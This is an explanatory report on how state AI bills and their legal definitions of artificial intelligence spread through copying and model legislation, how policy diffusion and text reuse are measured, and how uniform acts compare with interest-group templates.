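# Model legislation and early legal definitions of AI: how they spread and whether they lock in

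## Model bills, definitions and the argument about lock-in

Model legislation is bill text written in the hope that many legislatures will introduce it. American legislators have long used it for laws on subjects from sales contracts to data privacy, and in the past few years they have begun using it for artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no general AI statute, so the states have done most of the regulating. Many state bills must define "artificial intelligence" or specify which AI systems deserve special care, and legislators often take the wording from an earlier text. It is unclear whether definitions that were written early and copied widely will stay in force once they no longer fit the technology. Such a definition would be an example of lock-in, in which a rule that nobody would choose today survives because changing it is too burdensome or requires too many people to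 agree.

### How a state bill comes to be

A state bill starts with a sponsor, a legislator who wants a law on some subject but often has only a rough idea of the wording. The sponsor takes the idea to the legislature's drafting office, where lawyers turn it into statutory language, fit the new sections into the existing code and check for conflicts. The bill then goes to a committee, where many bills fail. If it gets through, it needs a majority in both chambers (Nebraska has only one) and, usually, the governor's signature.

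Legislative calendars are tight, and New Mexico's is a severe case. According to *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), its regular session in even-numbered years lasts 30 days at most, and members may take up only budget and revenue bills, subjects the governor puts before them, and bills the governor vetoed the session before. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page from the bill-tracking firm MultiState. The other legislatures mostly sit at the same time of year. One month into 2026, 38 of the 46 legislatures meeting that year were already in session, according to *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026), a survey by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, and most had finished by July. So a sponsor who files in January can't wait to see how a neighbor's bill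 turns out that spring, and can borrow only from text that already exists.

Legislators also have little staff. Outside the largest states, many hold another job, and few have their own policy aide, let alone one who knows machine learning. So it makes sense to start from existing text. Somebody has already argued over it, and if another state has enacted it, the sponsor can tell colleagues so. The text may even be the sponsor's own earlier bill. MultiState reports that of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, the bills died, and anyone who still wanted one had to refile it. CCIA, a technology trade association that follows all fifty legislatures, writes in *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that legislators "often borrow or mimic ideas and legislation from other states", though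 this is an experienced observer's impression and CCIA gives no measurement to support it.

A model bill, or template, is text written from the start for legislators to copy. Its writer may be a company, an advocacy group or an association of legislators. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization that publishes templates on many subjects, has one for AI, as Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* notes. A bill's sponsor can edit a template freely. Uniform acts, by contrast, are meant to be enacted with as few changes as possible, so that the law is the same in every state that adopts them. They are drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint. The best-known uniform act, the Uniform Commercial Code, governs sales and other commercial dealings.

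### What a definition does

A statutory definition is the clause that fixes what a term means in a law and so decides what the law covers. It overrides ordinary usage. If a traffic statute defines "vehicle" to include bicycles, then cyclists have to obey the rules for vehicles. The clause usually sits near the top of a bill, reads like housekeeping and gets less attention than the duties and penalties below it. An invented law of two lines is enough to show why it deserves more:

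> An employer that uses an automated hiring system shall tell each applicant that it does. "Automated hiring system" means software that ranks job applicants without human review.

As the law stands, only the first of these three employers has to tell its applicants anything. A warehouse company has software that scores applications and rejects the low ones, and nobody looks at the result. A hospital has similar software, but a recruiter reads the whole ranking before anyone gets a call. A shop owner types applicants into a spreadsheet, sorts them by years of experience and then reads the list.

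Removing the last three words, "without human review", leaves the first line, which contains the whole duty, unchanged. But the hospital must then comply, and on a literal reading the shop owner must too, because a spreadsheet is software and sorting is ranking.

Whether a definition is good depends on the duties attached to it, and a sponsor can copy the definition without those duties. Suppose a second state takes the shortened definition but replaces the notice with a yearly outside audit. The definition did little harm when a corner shop only had to give each applicant a one-sentence notice, but now the shop has to be audited every year.

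The wording of real bills differs just as slightly. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, cites two New York proposals describing generative AI as "self-supervised" models that produce synthetic content. (Self-supervised models learn from raw data without human labels.) A California law uses nearly identical language but omits "self-supervised," which makes it slightly broader. MultiState's *What Is AI?*, written in 2023 when the first wave of bills was arriving, warned that a broad definition could cover algorithms that companies had used for years. It also described how New York avoided this problem by outlawing intimate deepfakes that year without defining AI. Legislators added images "created or altered by digitization" to a statute that already covered intimate images.

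Many AI bills use definitions to create a risk tier, a category of AI systems with its own legal duties. Some tiers depend on what a system is used for. A "high-risk" system is usually one that makes or heavily influences a consequential decision, meaning one that seriously affects a person's job, loan, home or medical treatment, for example. Colorado enacted such a tier in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Other tiers depend on what went into building the system, such as computing power. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for "frontier" models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records, and those laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers above the threshold in California and New York must adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents, according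 to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026); Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. Developers below the threshold have none of these duties under those laws, so where it is set can greatly affect a developer's costs and workload.

### How many AI bills there are

The newest count for 2026 comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and staff in every state. Niparko, writing in late November, gives it as 1,539 AI-related bills introduced and 280 enacted, or about 18%. The survey by Gluck and colleagues is far narrower. It covers 210 bills in 42 states in 2025, of which 20, about 9%, had passed. The survey counts a bill as "enacted" once it has cleared the legislature, and nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision. If all nine had been vetoed, the share would have been about 5%.

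| Count | Period | What it covers | Bills introduced | Bills enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL, in Niparko | 2026, to late November | AI-related bills | 1,539 | 280 |
| Brennen | 2026, to July 1 | AI laws, without data center laws | – | 109 |
| Brennen | 2025 | AI laws, without data center laws | – | 159 |
| MultiState | 2025 | AI, broadly defined | 1,208 | 145 |
| MultiState | 2024 | AI, broadly defined | 635 | 99 |
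| Gluck and colleagues | 2025 | Bills likely to affect private companies | 210 | 20 |

The rows differ so much because the counters had to define AI legislation, which is the legislators' own problem over again. MultiState includes task forces, education budgets, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Gluck and colleagues leave out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law and several whole subjects, such as elections and housing. Even two counts of "private-sector" bills for the same year can be far apart: IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, cites an NCSL figure of 589 for 2025, against the 210 above. (NCSL's figure for 2023 was 86.)

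It is also unclear whether state activity is rising or falling. By NCSL's numbers, states appear more active in 2026 than in 2025. But Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, found 109 new laws by July 1, down from 121 at the same point in 2025, with fewer states taking part. California had not yet enacted any of its 2026 AI bills by then, so the gap may have closed since.

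The narrow count is probably the better guide to lock-in, because a bad definition does the most damage where it decides which companies have duties. The broad counts still matter because a careless definition of AI in a task-force bill, which binds almost nobody, stays in the state's code for the next sponsor to copy.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about early definitions comes down to four claims.

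1. AI bill text is copied.
2. Definitions travel with it.
3. Copied definitions are hard to change.
4. AI changes enough to make them misfit.

If all four claims are true of the same definitions, states will end up with definitions that fit the technology badly and are hard to fix. A clause that thirty states share does no lasting harm if each of them can fix it in a week, and even a clause that no one can change does no harm while it still fits. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim held for eight in ten AI definitions, independently of the others. All four would then hold for only about four in ten (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Independence is a doubtful assumption, because copying a definition may make it harder to change, in which case the share would be higher.

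Signs of copying are easy to find. State legislatures enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots (programs that imitate a friend or partner) in the first half of 2026, and Brennen reports that most of them build on the laws California and New York enacted in 2025. But a legislature can adopt another state's idea without copying its wording, and the argument about lock-in depends on copied wording. Only a comparison of the texts can show how much wording the laws share.

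Definitions seem to spread at least as readily as the rest of a bill, and sometimes without it. In 2025 no state enacted a law like Colorado's AI law, but Gluck and colleagues trace the influence of its two central terms, "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions", in laws from Utah and Montana. They also found that most states start from the definition of AI published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Texas adopted that definition verbatim.

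The shortage of time that leads sponsors to borrow text also makes such a clause harder to amend later. Texas enacted its definition in 2025, and its legislature cannot amend it before 2027 unless the governor calls a special session. An amendment has to pass as a bill, and MultiState estimates that on average fewer than 15% of state bills become law. That average includes many bills that never had a chance, so a small correction that nobody opposes should do better. Colorado rewrote the core of its law within about two years, which is some evidence against the view that early definitions become fixed.

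A definition can fit badly because it has become too narrow, so that new systems escape it, or too wide, so that it catches software nobody meant to regulate. Gluck and colleagues suggest that the risk assessments in current state laws may suit AI agents poorly. Agents plan and carry out tasks through many decision points, which makes the source of a harm hard to trace. This is some evidence that the technology is changing faster than the laws, but the part that may fit badly is the duty to assess risk, not the definition of AI. The OECD's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which plainly includes agents. Very general wording like this stays applicable longer, but it also covers a lot of old software.

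Wording tied to a particular technique or number is more likely to become outdated. A 2023 Rhode Island bill, which MultiState quotes, defined AI as technology that can "simulate human intelligence" and listed "reinforcement learning from human feedback" among its examples. That was a prominent way to train chatbots at the time. The list began with "including, but not limited to", so the example could become outdated without narrowing the law. An outdated numerical threshold, however, would still determine what the law covers.

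### The case for shared definitions

The most obvious of the good reasons to want the same definition everywhere is cost. A company that sells one product in twelve states has to work out only once whether the product is covered if the states share a definition. If each state has its own, the company has to do this twelve times and may get different answers. The hospital in the invented example would owe its applicants a notice in a state that struck the three words but not in a state that kept them, even though the software is the same. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, calls this inconsistency the central problem for small firms, ahead of any single rule, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, also lists varying definitions among the causes of higher compliance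 costs and legal uncertainty.

Both groups represent companies that bear these costs, and Jones gives no figure for them. The reasoning is still sound, and Gluck and colleagues also call consistent definitions essential to reducing the patchwork. It is harder to say how much consistent definitions would save, because two states can agree on every definition and still require companies to produce different notices, audits and reports.

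Shared definitions also make laws easier to compare. If two states impose different duties on the same class of systems, researchers can study which duties worked better without having to ask whether the results differ because the laws cover different systems. Shared definitions also help judges, because a court interpreting a borrowed clause can look at how courts elsewhere have read it.

The chatbot laws of 2026 share a common base with local variation, which is roughly what one would hope to see from states that learn from each other. Six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed them. Most kept the core of the earlier laws, such as a warning that the chatbot is not human, while the parties split over age verification and parental supervision. The learning would be more impressive if the later states had waited for results. They acted within about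 a year of the first laws, which is enough time to study the wording of a law but hardly enough to find out whether it works.

The benefits of uniformity are also the reason to fear lock-in. A shared definition is valuable because other states keep it, so a state that improves its own version gives companies one more variant to deal with, and courts and researchers one fewer clause to compare. The greater the benefits of uniformity, the more a state loses by amending first. Jones reports that CCIA prefers a "consistent national approach", which would take that problem away from the states, but Congress would then have to pass any later correction.

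## What policy diffusion is and how copied text is measured

Political scientists use the term policy diffusion only when one government's choice of policy affects the choices of others. Braun and Gilardi (2006) make this interdependence part of the definition. The fourteen states that passed companion-chatbot laws in the first half of 2026 are an example of diffusion if they acted because California and New York had gone first, but not if they acted for reasons of their own. Gilardi (2016) adds that diffusion is a process, whereas convergence, in which different states' policies become more alike, is an outcome.

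Convergence has other causes too. Two drafters can write the same phrase by coincidence, because there are few ways to say that the attorney general may bring a civil action. Coincidence is less plausible for longer phrases. States can also respond separately to the same event. If a chatbot harms a child and the story gets national coverage, legislators in several states may introduce bills at about the same time without having read each other's. Finally, states can draw on a shared source. Texas took its definition of AI from the OECD, and another state that does the same will match Texas word for word even if its drafters never read the Texas statute.

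The timing of adoptions doesn't show which of these happened. Braun and Gilardi note that states can adopt a policy one after another even when their decisions are fully independent. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) made the same point mathematically in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*. In their model, governments choose a policy without knowing how well it will work. In one version, each government learns only from its own experience, and in the other, governments also learn from each other's experiments. The two versions produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone.

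Wording is better evidence. If two forty-word definitions match exactly, a shared source is a plausible explanation, while accident and separate responses to the news are not.

### Four mechanisms

Research on policy diffusion among the states goes back at least to Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969). Walker built on studies of how farmers take up new technology and, as Boehmke and Skinner (2012) recount, shifted attention from states' yearly spending to when a state first adopts a program. Early studies sorted governments into leaders and laggards and found that the leaders were larger, wealthier and more cosmopolitan, but it was less clear why the others followed. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguished four reasons and tested them on the antismoking laws of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000.

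A government *learns* when it adopts a policy because the policy seems to have worked elsewhere. Shipan and Volden could not observe what city councils knew, so they measured the opportunity to learn as the share of a state's population already living under a given smoking restriction. A 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with 49% higher odds that a city would adopt the same restriction.

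*Competition* means that a government considers what it could gain or lose economically, given its neighbors' rules. A city that bans smoking in restaurants may lose diners to the next town. The odds that a city adopted a ban were 33% lower when the nearby population without a ban, relative to the city's own population, was one standard deviation larger.

In *imitation*, a government adopts a policy to resemble another government, regardless of what the policy does. Shipan and Volden compare it to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. A city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if its nearest larger neighbor already had one.

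*Coercion* comes mostly from higher levels of government, for example through conditions on federal grants. In the smoking data, it made local laws less likely. A state smoking law lowered the odds of a local one by 26%, and a state law that expressly preempted local rules lowered them by 94%.

These figures come from four separate models, and the mechanisms overlap. When Shipan and Volden put all four into one model, the effect of a larger neighbor, which measures imitation, shrank from tripling the odds to raising them by about 58%, mainly because the learning measure accounted for the rest. With a two-year delay, the imitation coefficient fell by almost half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This fits the theory that imitation is short-lived, since a city that wants to look like San Francisco has little reason to wait. The model still separates the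 mechanisms only roughly, because a city can learn from a large neighbor's ban, compete with it and imitate it at the same time.

Shipan and Volden studied whether cities adopted laws, so the following predictions about wording are inferences from their account of each mechanism. A state that learns by watching another state's law in operation should act later, keeping the clauses that worked and fixing the ones that didn't. A state competing for AI companies might match its neighbors' definitions to save those companies work, but impose lighter duties or smaller fines. Imitation should produce nearly verbatim text soon after a prominent state acts, perhaps including details that make no sense in the new state. If Congress made money depend on a particular definition, the same words should appear in many states at once, and the states' definitions should match the federal text more closely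 than they match each other.

By this reasoning, the chatbot laws look more like imitation than learning, because they followed their models so quickly. But Shipan and Volden point out that a policymaker who only wants to know how to get a measure adopted has all the relevant information on the day another government adopts it. Legislators who copy a law quickly may therefore still have learned about its politics.

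### Matching sequences of words

In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) measured copying across about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. These bills form some 125 billion pairs, too many to compare in full, so they first used a search engine to find the 500 bills with the most similar language to each one. They then ran each of these pairs through the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which was developed for matching genetic sequences.

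The algorithm finds the stretch of text where two bills use the same words in the same order, allowing for small differences. Each matching word adds 3 points, each mismatched pair of words subtracts 2, and each gap, where one text has a word that the other lacks, subtracts 3. These values come from an earlier experiment with 165 bills that experts had labeled by hand, where they did best at distinguishing pairs with reused text from pairs without it.

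To find the best stretch, the algorithm fills in a grid with one row for each word of the first bill and one column for each word of the second. The number in a cell, M(i, j), is the best score of any alignment that ends at word *i* of the first bill and word *j* of the second. It is the largest of four values:

- M(i−1, j−1) + 3 if the two words match, or M(i−1, j−1) − 2 if they don't
- M(i−1, j) − 3, which leaves a gap in the second bill
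- M(i, j−1) − 3, which leaves a gap in the first
- 0

The zero makes the alignment "local". Once penalties reduce the score to zero, the algorithm starts again, so two bills that have only one page in common can still score highly for that page. When the grid is full, the algorithm finds the highest number and traces the path back from it to recover the two matching passages. Linder and colleagues changed one detail by penalizing the first missing word in a run more heavily than the rest, because a drafter who inserts a six-word phrase has made a single edit.

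Bills also share a lot of text that has nothing to do with policy, such as the formula "Be it enacted by the Senate and General Assembly". Linder and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the vocabulary of each matched passage with that of 1,000 matched passages drawn at random. The more a passage resembles the random ones on average, the more its score shrinks:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity)

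A passage with an average similarity of 0.3 keeps 70% of its score. The researchers count definitions of legal terms among the common phrases that reveal little about a bill's policy, which is a problem for anyone tracing definitions. A definition of AI would keep most of its score in a collection of bills on every subject, where it is rare, but in a collection of AI bills alone, the most widely copied definition would lose the most because it would look most like boilerplate.

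Most pairs of bills shared almost no text. The median score across about 225 million alignments was 18, equivalent to six matching words in a row. About 1.3 million (0.6%) scored above 100, and 43,000 scored above 1,000.

Linder and colleagues checked in three ways whether high alignment scores indicate similar policies. One check used tables from NCSL, the legislatures' own research body, which group bills by subject. Two bills from the same table should score higher than two from different tables. The test used 1,000 bills from 34 tables, which gave about 490,000 cross-state pairs, 6% of them from the same table. Pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to share a table, but most pairs that shared a table scored lower than that. Alignment was clearly better than guessing but only slightly better than a simple comparison of vocabulary. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false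 alarms and misses, alignment scored 0.17, the vocabulary comparison 0.15 and guessing 0.06.

The next check used an existing map of which states tend to follow which, inferred from 35 years of adoption dates. Pairs in which one state tends to follow the other had 46% more text reuse than other pairs. The last check compared sponsors' ideology across roughly 90 million pairs of bills. Ideological distance made hardly any difference for the median pair, but among the highest-scoring pairs, bills shared much more text when their sponsors were ideologically closer.

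Together, the checks show that the method is seldom wrong when it reports a strong match but misses many bills with similar content, so a count of copied bills based on high alignment scores is better read as a minimum. Linder and colleagues also found that 0.66% of pairs of Republican bills from different states scored above 100, compared with 0.43% of Democratic pairs. There was no clear difference above 1,000. All of these bills predate the current wave of AI legislation, where the pattern could differ.

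### Counting words

The simpler method, cosine similarity, ignores the order of words. It lists how often each word occurs in each text and treats the two lists, A and B, as vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Here Aᵢ is the number of times word *i* occurs in the first text, and Bᵢ is the number of times it occurs in the second. Texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

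Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, applied this to nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, including stand-your-ground laws, school vouchers and bans on selling e-cigarettes to minors. They first removed numbers, punctuation, preambles and common words such as "the" and "of". Removing numbers is sensible when most of them are section references, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of frontier-model laws, because two bills that differ only in their compute thresholds could come out as identical.

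For each state that adopted a policy, the study compared its law with the law of every earlier adopter and kept the highest similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 100. These scores averaged 63. The study also aimed to find which legislatures copy most, but a state that never adopts a policy has no text to score, and this can distort the comparison. Suppose that legislatures with few staff pass a bill only when another state's text suits them, and otherwise drop the idea. The legislatures with few staff that appear in the data would then look like heavy copiers, partly because those that would have needed to rewrite the bill never passed it.

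Hansen and colleagues therefore used a two-stage Heckman selection model. The first stage estimates how likely each state that could still adopt a policy was to do so in a given year, based on factors such as its wealth, its ideology and whether a bordering state had already adopted the policy. It uses more than 5,000 observations, the great majority of which are cases where the state did not adopt. The second stage models the similarity scores of the 384 laws that passed. It includes a correction term, calculated from the first stage, for unobserved reasons to adopt that may also affect copying. The term was statistically significant, so a model of the adopters alone would probably have given biased results.

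Legislatures with longer sessions, more staff and better pay copied less. The statistical model predicts that a California law will score 20.7 points lower than a New Hampshire law on the same policy, which is almost one standard deviation. Another index of the same qualities gives a gap of about 14 points. The existence of a model bill raised similarity by more than nine points. These estimates are probably too high. The data violated one of the standard model's assumptions, and a version without that assumption implies a gap of about 13 points between the two states and an effect of about seven points for model bills. Staff budgets seemed to be the most important of the three resources, but that result was not statistically significant in the second version.

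Copying also increased as a policy spread. Each year since the first adoption added 0.87 points to a law's score and each place in the order of adoption added 0.40, so a state that acted ten years and twenty places later than another would score about 17 points higher. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that states experiment at first and then settle on a common text. If so, the wording would become more uniform as more states came to depend on it, which matters for lock-in. But part of the increase may come from how the score is calculated. It is the highest result from comparing a law with each earlier one, and later laws have more chances to match. The thirtieth state's law is compared with 29 others, and the second state's with only one.

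Hansen and Jansa (2020), in *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures*, extended the work to 18 policies and asked whether complexity affects how much states rewrite. States rewrote complex policies more than simple ones. Legislatures with more resources still rewrote more on average, but on complex policies those with fewer resources rewrote about as much. Most AI bills that regulate companies are surely complex, so this finding counts against the idea that small states will pass them unaltered. It is weaker evidence about definitions, because a legislature can rewrite twenty pages of duties and leave a two-line definition unchanged, and the score for the whole bill will mostly reflect the rewritten duties.

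### Two definitions compared by hand

Two invented definitions show how the methods differ:

> **State A:** Artificial intelligence means a computer system that makes predictions or decisions about people.
>
> **State B:** Artificial intelligence means a system that makes recommendations or decisions about consumers.

The first has 13 words and the second has 12. They share ten words in three unbroken sequences: "artificial intelligence means a", "system that makes" and "or decisions about". The alignment is below.

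| State A | State B | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| artificial intelligence means a | artificial intelligence means a | 4 × 3 = +12 | 12 |
| computer | (gap) | −3 | 9 |
| system that makes | system that makes | 3 × 3 = +9 | 18 |
| predictions | recommendations | −2 | 16 |
| or decisions about | or decisions about | 3 × 3 = +9 | 25 |
| people | consumers | −2 | 23 |

The score peaks at 25, so the algorithm ends the alignment at "about" and leaves out the last pair of words.

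To compute the cosine score, we first remove the common words "a", "that", "or" and "about". This leaves nine words in A and eight in B, six of them shared. No word occurs twice in the same text, so every count is 1 and the formula reduces to 6 / (√9 × √8) = 6 / 8.49 ≈ 0.71. If we kept the common words, the score would be 10 / (√13 × √12) ≈ 0.80.

The alignment score of 25 is barely above 21.8, the average for all the pairs Linder and colleagues compared, most of which have no policy in common. But the cosine of 0.71 equals the one Hansen and colleagues found for the Texas and Indiana laws on abandoned infants, and they think Indiana probably used the Texas law as a starting point. The alignment score is low because it grows with length, and State B's definition is so short that it could not score more than 36 even against a perfect copy of itself. Linder and colleagues suggest looking for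 highly similar policies among scores of 50 or more, which takes at least 17 matching words. A search with that cutoff would miss every copy of a definition shorter than 17 words.

A forty-word definition copied exactly would score 120 before the adjustment for boilerplate, which is high enough to stand out. But the algorithm as Linder and colleagues use it returns only the best alignment for each pair of bills, so if the two share a longer passage elsewhere, it may report that instead of the definition. Cosine similarity between whole bills is less likely to detect the copied definition, because forty words among five thousand hardly affect the result. To find out whether definitions spread, researchers have to extract the definition clauses and compare them with each other, as well as comparing the bills.

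### What a high score leaves open

Two texts can be almost identical and have opposite effects. Adding "not" to a forty-word definition would lower its alignment score from 120 to 117, and its cosine similarity might not change at all, because common-word lists often include "not". Cosine similarity gives a perfect score to "decisions by software about people" and "decisions by people about software", while alignment gives them only 7 points out of a possible 15. For *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021), Kim, Griggs and colleagues had people label 4,721 pairs of subsections from congressional bills on a five-step scale. The scale separates "identical" from "almost identical" because a single word can make a different policy, as with "tax credit" and "tax exemption".

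Small changes of this kind happen in real laws. Oklahoma's 2011 stand-your-ground law has a cosine similarity of 0.88 to Florida's 2005 law, one of the closer matches that Hansen and colleagues describe. Oklahoma extended the right to use deadly force in self-defense to people at work.

Alignment also often misses borrowed text. Kim and colleagues point out that it fails to match passages with the same content in a different order or in other words, and they trained language models on the labeled pairs to recognize them. A sponsor who paraphrases a definition has still borrowed it, and the paraphrase may cover exactly the same systems.

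Neither score shows who copied from whom, since comparing A with B gives the same number as comparing B with A. Hansen and colleagues assume the direction of copying by comparing each law only with earlier ones. This is reasonable for laws passed years apart but less safe in a session with many AI bills, where the bill that passes second may have been introduced first.

Two laws may also match closely because both copied the same source, such as OECD text or a template, and not because one copied the other. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this and reran their analysis separately for policies with and without a known model bill. Better-resourced legislatures copied less in both groups, so this finding holds even where the source is uncertain. To identify the source, researchers can include the suspected original in the comparison, as Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin did in *Capturing Business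 Power Across the States with Text Reuse* with templates from business groups. Copied errors can also help identify the source. The governor of Missouri once vetoed a bill for citing the wrong federal statute, an error that Hansen and colleagues trace to an ALEC template.

Finally, a score doesn't show whether a legislature studied a clause and decided to keep it or never read it closely. Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 2015 combined two borrowed provisions. One, already law in South Carolina, defined corporations as people, and the other, already law in Texas, let defendants invoke religious freedom in cases that did not involve the government. According to Hansen and colleagues, together they gave businesses room to discriminate legally against gay and transgender customers. Comparing the act with either state's law would have revealed the borrowing but not the effect of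 the combination. Indiana's lawmakers noticed that effect only after the act had passed, and they amended the act within days.

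## Uniform acts and interest-group templates

When several states' laws share a passage, it often comes from a template. The Uniform Law Commission debates each of its templates in public for years, while ALEC issues new ones every year and companies help write them. These practices affect the quality of the initial wording and whether anyone can correct it after states enact it.

### From proposal to uniform act

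Seven states sent members to the first meeting of the Uniform Law Commission in 1892, and every state had joined by 1912. The founders worried that Congress would impose a federal law if state laws differed too much, according to *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021). Gary is a commissioner, so this is partly an insider's account. The Commission now has more than 350 commissioners, none of whom draws a salary for the work (Uniform Law Commission, 2026).

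Anyone from a commissioner to an industry group can propose an act. A screening committee may hand the proposal to a study committee, which researches the subject, asks affected groups whether they would support an act, and recommends whether to draft one. The study committee writes no statutory text, and its work usually takes at least a year. The Commission's Executive Committee then decides whether to go ahead with drafting.

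If the Uniform Law Commission decides to draft an act, it appoints a drafting committee of commissioners from several states. A "reporter", usually a law professor, writes most of the text, and the American Bar Association sends an adviser. According to the Commission's *Drafting Committees*, a committee typically spends at least two years on a draft, holding two working meetings a year and presenting the draft at the annual meeting. Companies can influence these drafts too, but their opponents can see them do it, because the working meetings are open to the public and the Commission posts the drafts online.

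At the annual meeting in July, the commissioners go through each draft line by line. With some exceptions, a draft needs two of these readings, usually a year apart, and the committee revises it in between. At the second reading, the commissioners can vote to amend the text. Few drafts leave an annual meeting unchanged, according to LegiSource's *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* (2015). Finally, the 53 delegations (the fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands) vote on the act, with one vote each. To pass, it needs the votes of a majority of the delegations present and at least 20 in all.

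So an act usually takes three years or more from the start of study to approval, and legislatures consider it only after that. Commissioners must seek enactment in their home states, but a uniform act has to pass like any other bill. The Commission approved its current Parentage Act, which defines who is a child's legal parent, in 2017. Nine years later, a Pennsylvania version had passed one chamber and was in a committee of the other, according to *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026), an article from Stradley Ronon, the law firm of the Commission's president.

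The Commission calls a text a "model" act when states can achieve its main purpose by enacting only parts of it, or when the Commission expects more variation between states.

### Which acts the states adopted

The Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute, an organization of legal scholars and practitioners, took a decade to write the Uniform Commercial Code, with grants worth hundreds of thousands of 1940s dollars. Every state eventually enacted at least part of it. Many other uniform acts were enacted in far fewer states, as the record below shows. Most of the record comes from Gary and Rosenberg. The trade secrets adoption figure comes from the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025), and the land titles entry comes from *Uniform Law Commission Appoints New Study Committee on Model Marketable Title Act* (2022), a notice from ALTA, the title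 insurers' trade association.

| Act | Approved | States that enacted it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Commercial Code | 1951 | All, in whole or in part | Amended several times |
| Uniform Trade Secrets Act | 1979 | Nearly all (52 jurisdictions) | Amended in 1985; redraft authorized in 2025 |
| Uniform Transfers to Minors Act | 1983 | All | Revised in 2026 |
| Uniform Probate Code | 1969 | Fewer than half in full | – |
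| Uniform Marital Property Act | 1983 | Wisconsin only | Relabeled a model act |
| Model Marketable Title Act | 1990 | One | Withdrawn as obsolete in 2015 |
| Revised Articles 2 and 2A of the Commercial Code | 2002 | None | Withdrawn in 2011 |
| Uniform Statute of Limitations Act | 1937 | None | – |

The acts that spread furthest mostly deal with things that cross state lines, such as goods, investments and children whose parents live apart. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which gives electronic signatures legal force, also spread widely. The Marital Property Act, which didn't spread as far, would have given spouses equal ownership of marital property in states that had never had such a rule. The Commission says it generally avoids subjects where political differences make wide enactment unlikely, and Wisconsin's delegation traditionally doesn't promote acts that look controversial.

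Even where the table entry is "all", the states' versions can vary a lot. The original drafters of the Commercial Code were troubled by how much the states altered it. The Commission's staff or drafters count a state's law as an enactment if they judge it "virtually identical or substantially similar" to the uniform act. In Wisconsin, according to Gary and Rosenberg, legislators often make changes to keep an exception from existing law or to satisfy the state bar, and sometimes they change so much that the result may no longer count.

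### When uniformity pays

Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, found that states tend to adopt the Commission's proposals when a cost-benefit analysis favors uniformity. But the Commission also issues many acts for which the analysis doesn't favor uniformity, and its influence gets some of those adopted anyway.

States can also converge without a uniform act. *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1995) examines statutes on limited liability companies, which the states developed one by one. Kobayashi and Ribstein found that the statutes became much more alike where the benefits of uniformity outweighed its drawbacks, and that herd behavior did not explain this. But the process was partly guided. Gary and Rosenberg mention that Wisconsin's lawyers based their statute on a prototype from the American Bar Association.

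A cost function in Kobayashi and Ribstein (2011), in *Law as a Byproduct*, helps to show what uniformity costs. Each company has an ideal rule, x, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the companies' ideals are evenly spaced over that range. A statute is at some point s. A company under that statute bears a mismatch cost of

cost = τ(s − x)²

where τ is a constant for how expensive a misfit is. Because of the square, a rule that is twice as far from what a company needs costs it four times as much.

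Kobayashi and Ribstein use the function to compare statutes with private contracts, but it also works for comparing one uniform statute with two different ones. A single statute at ½ costs the companies τ/12 on average. If half the states put their statute at ¼ and the other half at ¾, and each company can choose the one that suits it better, the average falls to τ/48. Uniformity is then worthwhile only if it saves the average company more than the difference, τ/16, in lawyers' fees and other costs of dealing with two laws. But if companies can't choose, and half of them end up under each statute regardless of their needs, the average rises to 7τ/48, and the single statute is better even without counting the fees.

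The case for uniform acts depends a lot on whether companies can choose the law that applies to them. The owners of a small company can often choose which state's law governs the company, and the parties to a contract can often name the law that governs it. Kobayashi and Ribstein would rely on such choices instead of uniform acts. That is much less practical for AI rules that protect people who haven't signed a contract. For example, an employer can't escape a state's rule on hiring software by agreeing with the vendor to follow another state's law. The case for uniformity is therefore stronger for this kind of regulation than for contracts.

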